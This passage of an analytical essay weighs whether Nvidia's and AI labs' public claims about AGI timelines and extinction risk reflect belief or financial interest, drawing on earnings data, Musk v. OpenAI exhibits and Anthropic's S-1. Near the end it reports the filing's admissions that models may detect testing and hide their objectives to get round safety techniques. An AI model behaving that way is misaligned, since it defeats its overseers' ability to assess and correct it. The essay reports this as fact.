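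Nobody outside Nvidia's customers knows what share of its sales depends on expectations of AGI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-center revenue came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. AI labs rent computing power from cloud companies in both groups, so the labs' forecasts can affect sales to both. But a bank that buys chips to run today's models can use them whether or not AGI arrives.

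Nvidia's plans also depend on growth. Kress expects revenue to rise by about 75% in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. The last three quarters of the current year should bring in $342 billion, so growth at that rate would add more than $250 billion, or five times Huang's estimate for China. Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, and would still owe much of it if customers lost faith in AI.

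Nvidia's stake in China may exceed $50 billion, because Chinese companies also rent its chips abroad. In November the US barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The higher figure plus Huang's $50 billion is $112 billion, about a quarter of current data-center revenue. That total probably counts some customers twice, since a company that can buy chips at home has less need to rent them overseas.

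Kress said the new rules would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. So China adds little to Nvidia's earnings while the shortage lasts. The Chinese market would be worth much more if demand elsewhere weakened, and it may already be worth more than one year's sales suggest, because selling there could help defend CUDA against a rival.

On these figures, Nvidia has a larger interest in strong demand for AI than in China. But a purely self-interested Huang might reasonably devote his speeches to China rather than to predicting AGI, because he can influence export decisions more than demand. OpenAI already expects AGI and wouldn't order many more chips because he agreed. Officials in Washington listen to him about exports, and a single decision of theirs can open or close a market.

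The most profitable message would be that AI will have enormous economic value and pose only ordinary dangers, and Huang says something close to this. He told Stratechery that the technology industry, worth about $1 trillion, would enter a market of about $50 trillion as AI takes on work that companies now pay people to do. He tells officials that engineers can handle the risks. But an executive who loved the technology and had never thought much about AGI might say the same things.

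### What an early date is worth to a lab

Critics who accuse the labs of hype usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Investors and researchers value a lab more if they expect it to build AGI soon.
2. They base that expectation partly on what the lab tells them.
3. A warning that the technology could be catastrophic makes it sound more powerful.
4. The lab gains more in money and talent than the warning costs it.
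5. So the lab has a reason to predict AGI soon and to warn about it, whether or not it believes what it says.

When AGI arrives matters to investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the lab that built it and that investors want a return of 15% a year. If AGI were certain to arrive in three years, that $10 trillion would be worth about $6.6 trillion today, roughly eleven times the $0.6 trillion it would be worth if AGI were certain to arrive in twenty. A researcher who is offered shares can do a similar calculation, and may also want to be there when AGI is built.

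Forecasting that AGI will come soon can also help a lab with policymakers in Washington. It strengthens the case for keeping chips from Chinese competitors, which leaves more chips for American labs during a shortage. An early forecast doesn't always help in contracts. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft once tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, so the two companies had opposite interests in the date.

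It is less clear how much a lab can sway investors by talking. A fund about to invest billions can examine the lab's accounts, try its models and hire its own experts, and it knows the lab wants its money. But it can't test models that don't exist yet, so the lab's opinion probably influences investors most when they are judging what future models will do.

The claim that warnings of danger increase sales is the weakest part of the argument. A drug company wouldn't expect to sell more of a drug by announcing that it might kill patients. AI may be different, because a model that could help to attack a country might also help to defend it. But if warnings of extinction were generally good for business, we would expect other companies that sell AI to have made them too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". When Mark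 Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical".

The example of Microsoft and Meta doesn't rule out that warnings helped OpenAI and Anthropic early on. Microsoft and Meta already had huge businesses that regulators could damage, while the young labs had little to sell and needed to stand out and attract researchers who took the subject seriously. Those needs don't explain as well why a lab with large revenue would keep issuing warnings.

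Warnings can also hurt the company that makes them, which people who call them hype tend to leave out. Officials who believe the warnings may delay a model's release or take control of the model. A company that has publicly said its product could cause mass deaths will have trouble arguing in court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Businesses may hesitate to give such a product access to their data. A lab can also make enemies in a government that wants AI to grow quickly, as Anthropic has.

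A lab that wanted only capital could predict that AGI will come soon and promise that it will be wonderful. The lab would keep nearly all of the benefit of the early date and avoid most of these drawbacks. The hype argument therefore explains short timelines better than it explains warnings.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Critics also explain the warnings as regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest companies, turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. If a new law required safety tests costing $50 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The large lab might welcome the law because it would gain more from having fewer competitors than it would spend on the tests.

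The outcome depends on how the law treats small companies. If it exempts start-ups, only the large lab pays for the tests. A limit on the most capable models would also affect the frontier labs first. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators inside frontier companies, along with international cooperation. Anthropic and its largest rivals would have to admit the evaluators, but a company that only builds products on other people's models would not.

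Even so, the leading labs could benefit. If every frontier company had to slow down together, the one in front would find it easier to stay there, but if the rules bound only the leaders, their followers could catch up. A lab's warning alone therefore doesn't show whether the proposal that comes with it would serve the lab, because that depends on which companies the proposal covers.

### Accusations from Huang and Sacks, and the replies

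In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described his own fear of AI.

Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, spared companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer about SB 53 and small start-ups, but it leaves open whether Anthropic also hoped its existing safety practices would become law, so that its large competitors would have to adjust and it wouldn't. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had his own reasons to side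 with start-ups.

Huang made a similar charge in January 2026 on the podcast *No Priors*. Without naming anyone, he said that companies asking governments for heavier regulation may not be acting in society's interest, and complained that "very well-respected people" were spreading stories of the end of the world. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem* reports that Huang had earlier disagreed with Amodei's warning that AI could replace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It also reports that Amodei said Huang had misrepresented his views.

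At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, Huang said there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Sellers of defensive software do profit from fear of hackers, so the wish to sell products could explain some warnings about cyberattacks. It explains warnings of extinction much less well, because no lab sells a product that protects against extinction.

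Jacob Coxon had already denied the charge when he resigned from Anthropic that week, insisting that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Someone could say this whether or not it was true, although Coxon no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect. Huang's suspicion would also apply to Nvidia. Eighteen days after his remark, it released its software for confining AI agents, which customers have good reason to install if they fear uncontrolled agents.

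Huang went further in the CBS interview that month. He said that the doomsday claims made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but added that he didn't know what the motives were. This is a poor inference because people often believe things that make no sense to others, and the labs' leaders could be sincerely wrong. Someone who finds Huang's figure of 0% absurd could use the same reasoning to conclude that he must have ulterior motives.

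In the same interview he said that the labs were "actually not asking for more laws" but wanted relief from existing ones. In January he had accused companies of seeking heavier regulation. Both could be true if the labs wanted to replace old rules with new ones, such as a safety standard that protected compliant companies from lawsuits. Competing labs might also need an exemption from antitrust law before they could agree to slow down together. But he doesn't name a law in the remarks that Hong quotes, so the accusation is hard to check and hard for the labs to answer.

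Huang's critics say much the same about him. Bomey notes that Huang has a vested interest in optimism about AI, because Nvidia sells more chips if the industry grows and faces few restrictions. Nvidia also stands to gain as an investor, because it owns stakes in some of its customers. The business professor Erik Gordon told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book", but added, "I think he is genuinely a techno-optimist."

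The blogger thezvi is harsher about Huang's arguments but takes a similar view of his sincerity. Huang said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China already had the computing power it needed, and also that Nvidia's sales would help keep China's developers on CUDA. thezvi thinks Huang picks whichever argument favours selling chips there. But he also thinks Huang sincerely doesn't expect AGI or superintelligence, and that this is partly why Nvidia was slow to see how much computing power Anthropic would need. thezvi owns Nvidia shares, so at least his criticism of its sales to China doesn't help his own investments.

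### The opposite claim often pays too

Once a company has made a claim, it is easy to find a way the company profits from it. A fairer test is whether the company could also have profited from the opposite claim.

| Claim | Who gains if listeners believe it | Opposite claim that would also have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: AI is a controllable technology that the US can safely export | Nvidia, through sales to China and other countries | AGI is near, so American companies and their government must buy as many chips as they can |
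| Nvidia: there is no chance that AI will end the world by 2030 | Nvidia and its customers, through lighter rules | AI agents are dangerous, so every company needs Nvidia's software to confine them |
| Labs: AGI is a few years away | The labs, through investors and recruits | AGI is distant, so governments needn't restrict the labs and customers can rely on a stable product |
| Labs: AI could be catastrophic | The largest labs, if the resulting rules keep out rivals | AI is safe, so there is no need for new rules and businesses can adopt it everywhere |
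| Labs: China must not get advanced chips | American labs, through weaker rivals and a larger supply of chips | Exports are harmless, which would please Nvidia, a supplier and investor that several labs depend on |

The two claims in each row don't have to be equally profitable. A lab that needs to raise billions this year probably gains more from an early date than a distant one, and Nvidia would sell far more chips to frightened labs than copies of its safety software. But both claims are profitable enough that a critic could have attributed either one to greed.

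Financial interest is a better guide to the policies a company supports than to its forecasts. Nvidia would have had reason to oppose limits on its exports whether Huang expected AGI in 2028 or 2080. Someone who knew only Nvidia's accounts could have predicted that he would lobby over China, but not whether he would call AGI distant, imminent or, as he did in September, already here.

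## Private records and the testimony of staff

Most of what outsiders can read of the labs' private thinking about AGI comes from one lawsuit. Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. He gave it $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later started a competing lab, xAI. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. His lawyers obtained emails, text messages and Brockman's journal, and both sides have since published the parts they wanted people to see.

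People have less reason to pretend when they don't expect anyone to read what they write, but most private writing is meant for a reader. Brockman wrote his journal for himself, but the founders wrote many of their emails to Musk, who by his own account supplied about 70% of OpenAI's early cash, so any email telling him that AGI was close was also addressed to a donor. They were also careful about what they put in writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email", in correspondence that OpenAI (2024) published in its defence.

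Each side also chose documents to support its case. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence of greed and deceit, while OpenAI looked for evidence that it had needed billions of dollars to build AGI. Neither side was trying to establish when the founders expected AGI, so the passages on timing are probably less skewed than those on money. But OpenAI's defence is stronger if the founders thought AGI was within reach, since otherwise they had no need for the billions.

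### What the founders expected, and when

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose researchers would be paid like the staff of a start-up if it worked.

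Altman gave no date for AGI, but even before he had a lab to finance, he thought nobody could stop AI from being developed. That view was still convenient for an ambitious man, because if it is true, building AI does no extra harm and anyone who distrusts Google has a duty to compete with it. The email doesn't show whether Altman reasoned his way to that conclusion or wanted it from the start.

Four later messages bear on timing:

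| Date | Writer and reader | What the writer expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman | A chance above 10%, but perhaps not above 50%, that DeepMind creates "a deep mind" within two to three years | 2018 to 2019 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years, and the right algorithm two to four years later | 2023 to 2025 |
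| January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | He and Sutskever can convince "reputable people" that AGI "can really happen" within ten years | By 2028 |
| April 2018 | Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, to Musk | Rapid progress by a game-playing AI has people at OpenAI worrying that AGI will come sooner than they had thought | None |

Sutskever's email is the most detailed of these and also a request for money. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 chips to 5,000 and said that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. But he also made predictions that Musk could soon check. He promised that within seven weeks OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. Researchers still haven't solved them. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. A month earlier, he had promised that OpenAI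 would master a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month. It took OpenAI two months to beat the world's best players.

AGI in the usual sense did not arrive by 2025. Sutskever's errors suggest that he believed what he wrote, because someone inventing forecasts to win over a donor would have done better to stick to distant ones. The errors are also a good reason not to rely on his dates.

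Brockman's ten-year figure is harder to interpret. He put it under the heading "Fundraising" and reported what he could persuade others of, which may not be what he believed. "Can really happen" is also weaker than "will happen". He went on to say that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. If he regarded the ten-year figure as a sales line, he had good reason not to tell Musk, whom he was trying to keep as a supporter.

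Zilis was telling Musk what Altman had told her about his staff, so her message is third-hand. Even so, it describes people who changed their forecast because of a technical result. The result also worried them, which would be odd if they thought of AGI only as a way to raise money.

In the emails that the two sides have published, no founder tells another that AGI is further off than OpenAI claims. Such an admission would have helped Musk's lawyers argue that the founders misled a donor. To illustrate with invented numbers, if founders who didn't believe in AGI had a 20% chance of leaving a written admission that the lawyers then found and used, and founders who did believe had no chance of doing so, the absence of an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, in favor of belief. That would raise the probability that the founders believed from 50% to about 56%.

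The 20% figure may be too low, because the founders did admit in writing that they made other statements for strategic reasons. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Until then, he wrote, sharing everything was right "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." They were responding to a private warning from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who called their plan to publish AI openly "actually very dangerous". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes his warning among the trial exhibits. Hassabis had a lead to protect, but he evidently made this argument in private as well as in public.

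### The quarrel over control

In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and then fought over who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Zilis recorded that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman told the court in May 2026 that the co-founders had felt this way. They risked losing Musk, their largest donor, over control of a machine that didn't exist, which makes more sense if they thought it might exist soon. But people also fight over control of companies that have nothing to do with AGI.

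On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could let him become a dictator. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he cared so much about the CEO title. They also asked him whether AGI was "truly" his "primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals.

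This question shows that Altman's partners doubted his motives. They weren't asking whether he expected AGI, though critics might read it that way. Someone can be sure that AGI is coming and want above all to be in charge when it does. In his published reply to the thread, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, which didn't address their doubts.

Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had given up on the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. They had not seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded, because doing so seemed "so hubristic". They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who ignore safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

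This is some of the best evidence of sincerity in the record, because the two men were admitting a fault to people who could use it against them. It is also evidence that belief in AGI can be shallow. Although Sutskever had forecast AGI that July, they had negotiated for weeks like founders expecting to get rich from an ordinary start-up. If asked in August whether they expected AGI, they would probably have said yes and meant it, but their answer would have been a poor guide to how they were about to behave.

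### Brockman's journal

During the same negotiations, Brockman wrote in his journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought agreeing to Musk's terms would destroy the founders' freedom to choose and their financial prospects. Fortune (2026) dates the entry to September 2017 and reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the journal in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* dates the entry to August 2018. The earlier date fits better, since Musk had left the board by February 2018 and his terms were no longer on offer.

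On 16 January, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and printed longer extracts. One of them changes the meaning of a passage. Musk's filing quoted Brockman as writing that if they professed commitment to the non-profit and converted it three months later, "it was a lie", and presented this as worry about hiding a plan. In the longer extract, Brockman is deciding not to make a promise he might break. A few lines later, though, he concedes that Musk could "correctly" accuse them of hiding from him that they still hoped for a for-profit company.

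OpenAI was also selective about what it printed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* points out that OpenAI accepted that the journal was real but didn't address the passage about $1 billion.

Brockman also used his journal to question whether Musk believed in AGI. After talking to Zilis in November 2017, he noted that Musk wouldn't risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman asked, "then why not?" Musk had set himself a similar standard two years earlier, when he told Altman that if he really saw AI as a near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". But Musk could have believed in AGI while doubting OpenAI. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%", and by then he was pursuing AI at Tesla.

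The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Brockman why he hadn't given everything above his first billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm. Brockman hesitated, then said he had asked Altman how to donate, Sherwood News reports.

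Brockman plainly cared about money, but that isn't much evidence about his forecast. Someone who wanted to be rich would keep a share in OpenAI if he believed AGI was coming, because the share would be worth most if it arrived, and he might keep it even if he didn't, as long as other people kept buying the company's products and shares.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether the founders were honest with Musk, let alone whether they believed in AGI.

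### What Microsoft's executives thought they were buying

Microsoft was also a defendant, and its internal emails show how a well-informed investor reacted to OpenAI's talk of AGI. GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from the case, describes them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. In January 2018, when OpenAI wanted a larger deal for computing power, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that he had visited the lab a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a mere supplier of chips, "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

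Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Altman announced that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, echoed him. But in the emails that GeekWire quotes, Nadella's colleagues gave competitive and financial reasons for the investment. Scott had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to profit mainly from OpenAI's spending on its cloud. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, citing its mission, but Hood remarked that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and not "terribly altruistic".

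Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he had feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM", a phrase opposing lawyers took from an April 2022 email. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* also reports that Microsoft had projected a return of $92 billion.

Microsoft needed OpenAI's models to be good and to run on its cloud, neither of which required AGI. So its investment is poor evidence that informed outsiders shared the founders' forecasts. The investment also counts against critics' view that talk of AGI brings in the money, because the largest investor had heard that talk for years and invested when it saw a threat from Google. In 2023 Nadella said publicly that he wasn't worried about AGI showing up fast, which is consistent with these emails.

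### Staff who stay and staff who leave

Employees can report what their colleagues say in casual conversation, which court-ordered documents don't capture. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that he and his colleagues sincerely feared extinction. His claim is mainly about danger, but anyone who fears extinction by 2030 must also expect very powerful AI by then.

A resignation can also be a costly signal. Suppose a researcher forfeits $5 million in unvested shares by leaving. If he thinks there is a fair chance that AI will kill him before he can spend the money, the shares are worth less to him than to a colleague who expects a long retirement, so forfeiting them is a good signal of his fear. The signal is weaker if another lab will replace the shares.

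But one man's resignation doesn't show what his former colleagues believe. The most frightened employees are the most likely to quit and speak out. An employee who thinks his colleagues exaggerate has little reason to say so publicly, since he would annoy them and might lower the value of his own shares. The scarcity of such statements is therefore weak evidence that nobody at the labs has doubts.

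Staff who stay at the labs while calling the work dangerous may seem insincere, but they have a coherent reason to stay. They usually argue, as Altman did in an email of May 2015, that someone will build AI anyway and it had better be someone careful. They also have a financial reason to accept this argument, because staying lets them keep their salaries.

OpenAI's early staff are better witnesses than its present ones, because they had less to gain. The Verge reports that in June 2015 Altman proposed that researchers should have a "significant financial upside" that was "uncorrelated to what they build". The following February Brockman was offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, which they could take as shares in other companies. One candidate, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting. Building AGI would not have made these people rich,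 so money doesn't explain their interest in it. But they may have joined to work with talented colleagues or to publish freely, without expecting AGI soon.

OpenAI's pay also affected who stayed. "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp," Brockman told Musk in January 2018. The researchers who remained cared unusually little about pay or were unusually committed to the mission, so their shared belief in AGI is weak evidence of what the average AI researcher thought.

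The incentives at OpenAI changed as it grew. Mira Murati, a senior executive, testified about notes she made in 2022, when the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that they needed to reach it to secure Microsoft's next investment. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft calculated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire the whole team and match its pay and unvested shares, GeekWire reports. Employees who said in 2023 that AGI was near had a financial interest in being believed that recruits in 2016 did not have.

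In August 2018 Altman told Musk that he didn't plan to take any shares in OpenAI's new company. "I'm not doing this for the money anyway," he wrote, but if it turned out that OpenAI would build "something valuable" rather than AGI, "then maybe I'd want equity". In 2022 he told Musk that he still had none. The condition he attached makes sense for someone who took AGI seriously, and the term sheet he enclosed included a warning to investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". But Altman was already wealthy, and giving up shares doesn't rule out that he wanted power, as Brockman and Sutskever suspected.

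### The lack of private evidence from Nvidia

No comparable collection of Nvidia's private messages about AGI appears to be public. In an April 2016 exchange included in the exhibits in Musk's case, Musk asked Jensen Huang whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer. He said OpenAI aimed to develop "safe AGI (and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions)". Huang promised to "make sure OpenAI gets one of the first ones", and another exhibit is a photograph that appears to show him delivering it.

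So Huang knew ten years ago that a customer was trying to build AGI and that its chairman feared the result. He didn't say in his reply whether he expected the customer to succeed. A supplier would have sent the same friendly reply whether he expected AGI in five years, in fifty or never, so it is almost no evidence of what Huang believed (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

The lack of internal Nvidia documents is not evidence either way about whether Huang is sincere. Musk's lawyers searched OpenAI's files with a motive to find embarrassing admissions, so the fact that they published none about AGI is informative. Nobody with the same powers seems to have searched Nvidia's files for its views on AGI. A company's private forecasts can contradict its public ones for years before outsiders learn of it, as Exxon's did on climate, so Nvidia's documents would be worth seeing, but we shouldn't guess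 what they contain.

Nearly all the private evidence concerns OpenAI, so it is thin for the other labs as well as for Nvidia. Most of the passages on timing are also more than eight years old. Anthropic didn't exist when OpenAI's founders wrote them, and Hassabis appears mainly as the rival they feared. Concluding from Sutskever's emails that "the labs" believe in AGI means extending evidence about one company to several.

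The imbalance can mislead in either direction. Readers know from the journal a court made Brockman hand over that he wanted a billion dollars. They also know that he and Sutskever rebuked themselves for forgetting what AGI might do to the world. They have no similar record of Huang that could reveal his private motives or show him taking his own claims seriously. Nvidia's internal demand forecasts would be the most useful documents, if they set out what its planners assume AI will be able to do in 2030 and how much of the labs' spending would continue if AGI failed to appear.

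## What the companies tell investors under securities law

Anyone can read what Nvidia tells its shareholders and, since 26 October 2026, what Anthropic tells people who might buy its shares. Investors who lose money can sue over these statements, so a false one may cost a company more than a false remark in an interview. The cost depends on the kind of document and where in it the statement appears.

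### What a false statement costs

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement was false or misleading on an important point when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. Companies keep amending an S-1 until shortly before trading begins because they can be sued over the version that takes effect.

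Annual reports and earnings calls carry less legal risk than an S-1, the filing for an initial public offering. A shareholder who sues over a statement in one usually relies on the SEC's rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, and must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In 1995 Congress added a protection for forecasts. If an executive predicts next year's revenue, labels it a forecast and says specifically what could go wrong, shareholders who sue over it will generally lose, however bad the forecast was. Congress excluded initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an S-1 if it came with specific warnings, but that defense is less dependable.

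In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion in a registration statement is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, and can be misleading if it leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. So if a company wrote "we believe AGI is three years away", a court might have to decide whether its managers believed it. In practice, shareholders would need private records to prove that they didn't. Judges also dismiss vague optimism as ordinary sales talk.

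The risk factors section of a filing, which warns investors what could go wrong, tends to include too much. Investors can sue over a danger the company left out, but they lose nothing when it warns of one that never comes, so lawyers put in almost anything plausible. They have to be careful mainly about tense, because courts have found it misleading to warn that something "may" happen when it already has.

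| Type of passage | How the law biases it | What it can reveal about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | Towards listing too many dangers | Little, unless it admits a specific fact that outsiders could check |
| Description of the business in an S-1 | Towards modest claims | Which ambitions the company is willing to defend in court |
| Forecast in an S-1 | Towards caution or silence | A good deal, if the forecast is specific |
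| Forecast on an earnings call | Slightly towards caution | What managers expect over the next quarter or year |

### Anthropic's warning about extinction

Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, and the public version followed on 26 October. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

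The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear extinction. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Whether or not he believed his estimate, leaving the danger out of the S-1 after stating it publicly would have given any angry shareholder an easy argument against the company. Suppose a company whose leader had made such a statement would include the warning 95% of the time if its leaders believed it and 85% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.12, which would raise a 50% probability of belief to 53%.

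The risk of being sued by shareholders explains a warning about extinction less well than a warning about hacking or lawsuits, because no shareholders would survive extinction to sue. The company would be at risk only if people survived and the share price fell, for example after a smaller disaster frightened the public.

The length of the risk section is slightly better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the warning itself. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which draws on a Reuters report about Anthropic's draft, counts about 80 pages of risk factors in a main text of 261 pages, or 31%. SpaceX, which owns Musk's lab xAI and listed its shares in June, used about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%. SpaceX also builds rockets, so its lawyers had less reason to dwell on AI. But the Reuters report found that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their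 product could lead to human extinction. If securities law alone compelled an AI company to say this, SpaceX should have said it earlier, so Anthropic's managers had some choice when they included the warning.

Some of the narrower admissions are more informative. In the draft, Anthropic conceded that its models may notice when researchers are testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the public version, it said that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. None of this would reassure a bank deciding whether to give Claude access to its systems. A court could also compare these claims about the company's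 own research with its internal records. The admissions support the view that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but they have little to do with when AGI will arrive.

The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The wording partly supports him. In one sentence, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic says AI threatens humanity if it is misused, replicated, weaponised or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy, without specifying who would misuse it or allow it that autonomy. But elsewhere Anthropic says plainly that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently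 and at scale without human intervention".

Thezvi's complaint is some evidence against the view that Anthropic advertises extinction to make its product sound powerful. An offering worth tens of billions of dollars was the company's best opportunity yet to do so, but Thezvi, a close reader who fears extinction himself, thought it now said little about the risk.

### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

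Anthropic made a bolder claim about what AI will achieve. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) quotes its belief that AI will transform every sector of the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet". Electricity and the internet are Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples of normal technologies, so Anthropic has rejected their view in a document its shareholders can sue over. The sentence begins "We believe", which brings it under the rule in *Omnicare*. A judge might still call it sales talk, since nobody could say when a buyer would know it was wrong.

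The prospectus also describes "Powerful AI", which "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times. This is a higher standard than AGI in the usual sense, which only requires AI to match skilled people. Such AI would also control robots and laboratory equipment, and run for weeks with little or no human help.

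Thezvi reads "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and takes the phrase to mean recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. The phrase also appears in Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* as the name of a future stage, dated only "20XX?", when agents can build and train new models by themselves. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

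Many companies warn that faster rivals may overtake them, but few make their success depend on a technology that many experts doubt will work. An Anthropic executive who privately thought that AI would never contribute much to AI research could have described the business more safely, for example as selling better coding tools to more customers. This passage is therefore better evidence of belief than the warning about extinction. But it concerns the direction of Anthropic's research, and a company can expect AI to speed up its research without expecting AGI within five years.

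### The November amendments

On 2 November Anthropic filed an amendment with a more specific claim. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had clarified in April that the definition roughly means AI doubling the rate of progress.

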